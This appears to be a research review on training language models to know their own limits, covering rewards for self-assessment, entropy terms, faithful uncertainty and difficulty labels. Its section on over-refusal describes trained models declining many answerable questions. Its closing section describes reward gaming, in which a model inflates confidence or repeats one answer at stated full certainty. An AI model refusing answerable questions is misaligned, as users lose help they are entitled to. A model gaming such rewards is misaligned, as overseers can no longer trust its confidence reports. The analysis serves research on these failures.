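The reward is one point for a right answer plus one point for accurately saying "Yes" or "No" to whether the model knows the answer. If only the second part were rewarded, a model could get full reward by answering everything wrongly and always saying "No". A model with probability p of being right earns 2p on average for "Yes" and 1 for "No", so it should say "Yes" when p is above 0.5.

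The researchers optimise this reward with an evolution strategy. They make many copies of the model, add different random noise to each copy's weights, and score the copies on pairs of questions. They then move the original weights towards those of the copies that scored well, and repeat. The method doesn't calculate gradients, so a score can depend on two separate runs.

In five open-weight models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, d′ rose from 0.04–0.64 before training to 0.89–1.02 afterward. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.94 and 0.95 without this training. They answered 85% and 93% of the questions correctly, so they made far fewer errors than the open-weight models, and those errors may have been harder to detect. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell by one point, so greater skill at trivia doesn't explain its gain in d′.

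Question difficulty might explain this. The probability that the three trained Qwen models gave to "Yes" separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' question-only baselines did at least as well on the same trivia collection, although they were predicting whether other, mostly larger models would answer correctly.

Park and colleagues ran a better control with invented facts. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on half of a set of questions about fictional events, and it then answered about half of the full set correctly. Next, they applied the evolution strategy using only real trivia. On the fictional questions, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65. Real-world fame can't have helped, because the events were invented.

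This experiment comes close to separating a model's own retrieval from the difficulty of a question, because the researchers chose what the model learned. They conclude that familiar cues don't explain the result. But the model was trained on half of these questions, so it could have recognised their wording without checking whether it could retrieve an answer. Rewording the questions would test this. Even recognition alone would be information about this model's history, which a model without the same training would lack.

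The researchers also tested a format they had not used in training, in which one prompt asks the question and allows "I don't know". Their strictest score counts a question only if the original answer's correctness, the "Yes" or "No", and the choice to answer or decline all agree. Training raised this score from 29% to 60% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, above the 51% it would have scored by always claiming to know. But the 7-billion model scored 55%, below the 61% it would have scored by always claiming to know, and the 1.5-billion model scored 46%, below the 58% it would have scored by always claiming not to know. A d′ for this format would be more informative than this score.

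Finally, Park and colleagues found that applying only the largest 10% of the weight changes to the 1.5-billion model produced about 75% of the gain. They suggest that the model might have a specialised subnetwork for metacognition. However, an evolution strategy builds its weight change by adding up random noise. If the changes follow a normal curve, the largest 10% account for about 44% of the total squared change, so some concentration would occur even without such a subnetwork.

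### Sorting knowledge before adding to it

Chen and colleagues use uncertainty both to select training material and as part of the training objective. Their measure is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in an answer:

U = −(1/T) · Σ log p_t

For an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, U is 0.51. They find that average accuracy follows a·e^(−U) + b, where a and b are fitted constants, which they call the Structural Decay Law. Since e^(−U) is the geometric mean of the token probabilities (0.6 in the example), the law amounts to a calibration curve in which average accuracy rises linearly with that mean. The fit uses averages over 100 bands of uncertainty, which smooths out differences between questions in the same band.

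The method has two stages. In the first, the model answers each question 16 times, and the researchers record which answers were right and how uncertain each one was. A prompt then has the model sort the question into one of three groups using its average accuracy and uncertainty:

| Group | Typical pattern | New training material |
|---|---|---|
| Mastered | Mostly right, low uncertainty | Comparisons and wider connections |
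| Confused | Inconsistent answers | Clearer wording and smaller sub-questions |
| Missing | Mostly wrong, high uncertainty | Definitions and basic facts |

The researchers fine-tune the model on the new material, which draws on Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. The sorting depends on the correct answers, so it isn't self-assessment in any strong sense. If uncertainty follows accuracy as regularly as the law suggests, uncertainty may also add little information once the accuracy is known.

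The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its own outputs. The ordinary version samples a group of answers to each question and calculates an advantage for each:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If one of four answers is right and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the right one has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward doesn't change the model.

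To the usual objective, which also includes a small penalty for moving away from the starting model, Chen and colleagues add

λ · average of (α · entropy), with α = +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one

Training minimises this quantity, so it lowers entropy on correct answers and raises it on incorrect ones. Unlike the advantage, the term still has an effect when the answers in a group are all correct or all incorrect.

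They tested the method on 11 question-answering datasets, three of which had also supplied training questions. These are the average accuracies, in per cent, with each column adding to the one before:

| Model | Untrained | Targeted fine-tuning | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19.35 | 26.08 | 37.86 | 39.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.76 | 29.15 | 43.91 | 44.97 |
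| Qwen2.5-14B | 30.16 | 34.53 | 49.09 | 50.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.91 | 36.52 | 49.71 | 51.44 |

Qwen2.5-7B gained 19.21 points in total. Ordinary reinforcement learning contributed 14.76 of them, targeted fine-tuning 3.39 and the entropy term 1.06. The term helped all four models, so its benefit is probably real, but it is small. More than a quarter of the 1.06 points comes from four extra right answers on Bamboogle, a set of only 125 questions.

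Most of the total gain also seems to come from changes in how the model answers rather than from new knowledge. When prompted to answer GSM8K questions directly, Qwen2.5-7B scored 5% before training and 52% after. The untrained model scored 91% when prompted to reason step by step.

The value of sorting the questions is less certain. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of examples reached 27.98%. Chen and colleagues' material added 1.17 points, but the Wikipedia passages might account for that gain. Removing the confused questions lowered the average by 0.92 points, more than removing either of the other groups, but two thirds of the drop came from one dataset, 2WikiMQA, which had supplied training questions. Randomly reassigning questions to the three groups would show whether the sorting matters, but the ablation doesn't include this test.

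Repeating both stages raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy to 48.29%. Without a comparison to two rounds of ordinary reinforcement learning, it's unclear how much of this extra gain depends on uncertainty.

Calibration also improved, with the expected calibration error falling from 60.41 points in the untrained model to 24.34 after two rounds. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 86% before training and 73% after it. In that case, about 22.5 points of the 36-point improvement came from higher accuracy and the rest from lower confidence.

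Because Chen and colleagues measure uncertainty only from output tokens, their results do not show that training made an internal representation more accurate.

### Refusing too much

The entropy term had a larger effect on refusals than on accuracy. Chen and colleagues gave versions of Qwen2.5-7B a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions and encouraged them to reply that an answer was unknown when they thought so. The final column applies Park and colleagues' d′ formula to the published rates, with answering counted as "Yes":

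| Version | Answered when answerable | Answered when unanswerable | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 57.6% | 33.1% | 0.63 |
| Kapoor and colleagues' method | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.04 |
| BARREL | 24.8% | 23.6% | 0.04 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 21.2% | 5.4% | 0.80 |
| With entropy term | 63.4% | 20.9% | 1.15 |

BARREL uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to withhold doubtful answers. Both BARREL and the method from Kapoor and colleagues made the model refuse much more often, but almost regardless of whether a question had an answer. Kapoor and colleagues' method would look like the best of the five if judged only on the unanswerable questions, where the model correctly refused 98% of the time.

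Ordinary reinforcement learning improved discrimination slightly and made the model far less likely to answer. Adding the entropy term improved discrimination further and removed this side effect. This is the best evidence that the term is useful. But whether a question is answerable doesn't depend on which model is answering it, so the test doesn't show that the model can detect its own limits.

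Chen and colleagues report that the version trained with ordinary reinforcement learning got 46.56% of the answerable questions right. That figure must come from a separate test in which it had to answer, because when it could refuse, it answered only 21.2% of them and so could have got at most 21.2% right.

They blame the penalty for moving away from the starting model. When every sampled answer is wrong, the reward gives no direction, and they argue that the penalty then pulls the model back towards refusing. But the untrained model refused 42% of answerable questions, while the version with ordinary reinforcement learning refused 79%. A pull towards the model's earlier behaviour can't by itself explain that increase. The fine-tuning stage might already have made refusals more common, but the published table omits that stage.

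Kapoor and colleagues' method may have failed in this comparison because its training labels were unbalanced. Chen and colleagues applied it to a model that got only 23% to 37% of the questions right on the three training datasets, so most of its answers would have been marked wrong. A model that learned only this base rate would have declined nearly every question. The result may not reflect how the method performs with more balanced data.

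The reward can also create over-refusal. If a right answer scores 1, a refusal scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −w, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the chance of being right exceeds w / (1 + w). With w = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with w = 4 it is 80%. A developer who penalizes errors heavily will therefore get many refusals even from a model with excellent self-knowledge.

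Training can't easily supply information that the signal lacks, whatever penalty the developer sets. For example, Cheang and colleagues' training to decline to answer worked much less well on errors that resembled genuine recall.

### Rewarding predictions about confidence

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to express their uncertainty faithfully. Stated confidence is faithful if it matches how consistent the model's answers are across repeated samples. The model states a confidence for each sentence of its reply, and the reply's faithfulness, F, is the share of sentences whose stated confidence is close to the measured consistency.

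They then prompt the model to predict F and compute

Z = 1 − (predicted F − actual F)²

When a reply's faithfulness reward is above average, the training method multiplies the excess by 1 + Z. This gives more weight to faithful replies when the model also predicts their faithfulness well. The reward also includes separate terms for correctness, agreement between confidence and correctness, and format.

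If the actual F is 0.75 and the model predicts 0.65, the multiplier is 1.99. A much worse prediction of 0.25 still gives a multiplier of 1.75, compared with 1 in ordinary reinforcement learning. The method could therefore mainly nearly double the weight on faithfulness, regardless of how accurate the prediction is. Comparing it with a constant multiplier of about 1.9 would be a closer test than comparing it with ordinary reinforcement learning.

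These are the comparison's faithfulness scores, where 1 is perfect. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues trained the models on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and tested them on that set and nine others, including HaluEval, which is about hallucinations.

| Model and test | Untrained | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Metacognitive feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all ten datasets | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
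| Qwen3-8B, all ten datasets | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-8B, HaluEval | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.82 |

The improvement of "up to 63%" over ordinary reinforcement learning reported in the abstract is for Qwen3-8B; for Llama it is 9%. Ordinary training nearly matched metacognitive feedback on PopQA itself, but in Qwen3-8B its gain did not carry over to most other datasets. Metacognitive feedback kept the score between 0.82 and 0.86 on all ten datasets. It also averaged 0.80 or more when the researchers trained on maths word problems, HaluEval or questions about what can be answered.

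This is impressive generalisation, but the training results may vary a lot between runs. The researchers usually had the model rate how well its wording matched its confidence, then chose the highest- and lowest-rated examples to make up the 2,000 used for training. When they chose examples at random, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 55% to 23%. The choice of examples alone seems unlikely to cause such a large drop, so repeated runs would make all these comparisons more convincing.

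Faithfulness also has the same limit as Llama's reports of its uncertainty. To be faithful, a model that consistently makes the same error should state high confidence in it. On Llama, metacognitive feedback produced more faithful reports than ordinary reinforcement learning but a worse Brier score, 0.26 against 0.20. This score is the average squared difference between the sampling-based confidence and correctness, so lower is better. On Qwen3-8B, metacognitive feedback had the better score, 0.19 against 0.26.

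### Rewarding written plans and labelling difficulty

Some training that researchers call metacognitive doesn't use a signal from the model at all. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition as Reward*, have a model list the facts a problem requires, write a plan, look back for anything it missed and then answer. A larger model grades the text, and the reward is

(k + r) / n + a · (1 − 0.3 · s) + c

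Here n is the number of facts on a reference list written by GPT-5.1, k is how many of them the model names at first, and r is how many it adds later. The value a, between 0 and 1, is how closely the model follows its plan, s is 1 if it takes a shortcut, and c is 1 if its answer is right. Suppose a model names three of five facts and later adds a fourth. If it follows its plan with a = 0.9 but takes a shortcut, and its answer is right, it scores 0.8 + 0.63 + 1 = 2.43.

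Across ten science and medical benchmarks, this training raised Qwen3.5-9B's average score from 64.6% to 67.6%. The model reached 65.0% when trained with the same algorithm but rewarded only for the final answer, so the extra feedback helped. The comparison doesn't show that metacognition was responsible, because answer-only training also lacked GPT-5.1's lists and the judgments of a 397-billion-parameter grader.

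The researchers' ablations suggest that this outside help matters. On science, accuracy was 67.6% with the large grader, 65.9% with a grader the same size as the model, and 64.1% with answer-only training. On medicine, the same-size grader gave 66.6%, hardly better than the 66.4% from answer-only training. When the researchers removed the reward for right answers, accuracy on science was still 66.5%, well above the untrained model's 63.8%, which suggests that the model learns from a list of the relevant facts much of what it would learn from the answer. The trained model also improved on most of the maths tests, which its training data did not cover, but became slightly worse on two logic datasets.

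Difficulty training also targets something other than what its name suggests. In *Think How to Think*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) wanted reasoning models to write less on easy problems. They labelled problems by dataset, with GSM8K as easy and MATH as hard, then fine-tuned the models to begin each solution with a sentence classifying the problem as easy or hard. The training solutions were short ones from an ordinary chat model for easy problems and long ones from a reasoning model for hard problems. A second stage trained the models to skip needless checks and escape loops.

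Training raised the share of GSM8K problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B classified as easy from 14.9% to 98.3%, and the share of AIME problems it classified as hard from 16.7% to 96.7%. Its average GSM8K solution shrank by 74%, from 1,057 tokens to 275, while accuracy rose from 91.5% to 92.9%. On AIME, which was not in the training data, solutions were 29% shorter with no change in accuracy.

The savings are real, but the model learned to recognise what kind of problem it faced, not how likely it was to fail. The labels were the same for models of every size. Liu, Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest using the model's own success rate instead. Learning from short solutions was apparently enough to produce most of the saving, because when they left the difficulty sentence out of the training, GSM8K solutions were still only about half their original length.

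One piece of evidence from inside the model is that it was more confident about the first token of its reply after training. This confidence rose for both easy and hard problems, as it would if the model had learned a fixed opening, so the rise is weak evidence that the model represents difficulty any better.

### When the signal becomes the target

Rewarding a signal can make it less informative. If a developer rewards a model for being confident because its confident answers tend to be right, the easiest way for the model to get more reward is to be confident about everything. One method in Chen and colleagues' comparison, CRew-DPO, uses the model's own confidence as a reward. It raised accuracy by 1.1 points over the fine-tuned model it started from, but increased the calibration error from 58.73 to 61.06.

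Park and colleagues' reward and the entropy term both avoid this because they depend on right answers, so a model can't increase its reward by becoming confident in its errors. But both need an answer key, so they can't be used directly on essays or open research questions, where a reliable signal of confidence would be most useful.

Faithfulness training has another loophole because its main target doesn't require an answer key. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues measure a model's confidence from samples of the same model they are training, so it could earn the reward by giving the same answer in every sample and always stating 100% confidence. Their rewards for correctness and calibration discourage this, and the trained models remained faithful at both low and high confidence. They also cite earlier findings that reinforcement learning on a model's own feedback can improve results at first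 and then worsen them. They argue that rewarding judgments about performance, instead of confidence itself, avoids this problem.

Researchers can check any of these methods with a measure that training never rewards. Park and colleagues partly did this by training on "Yes" and "No" and then testing "I don't know". For the entropy term, a researcher could fit new probes to the hidden states before and after training. If entropy became more accurate but the probes did not, training would have mostly improved the output. If the probes got worse, the model would have become better at displaying confidence while losing information about its errors. Testing several attempts at the same question would also show whether training had done more than teach the model which questions are hard.

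Later changes to a model can also break the connection. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* compares models whose abilities have declined for different reasons, including storing the weights at lower precision, damaging part of the model's memory and cutting its reasoning short. Some stayed highly confident after losing much of their ability, and models with similar accuracy often differed greatly in calibration. A developer who trains a model to give calibrated confidence and then compresses it would need to measure its calibration again.
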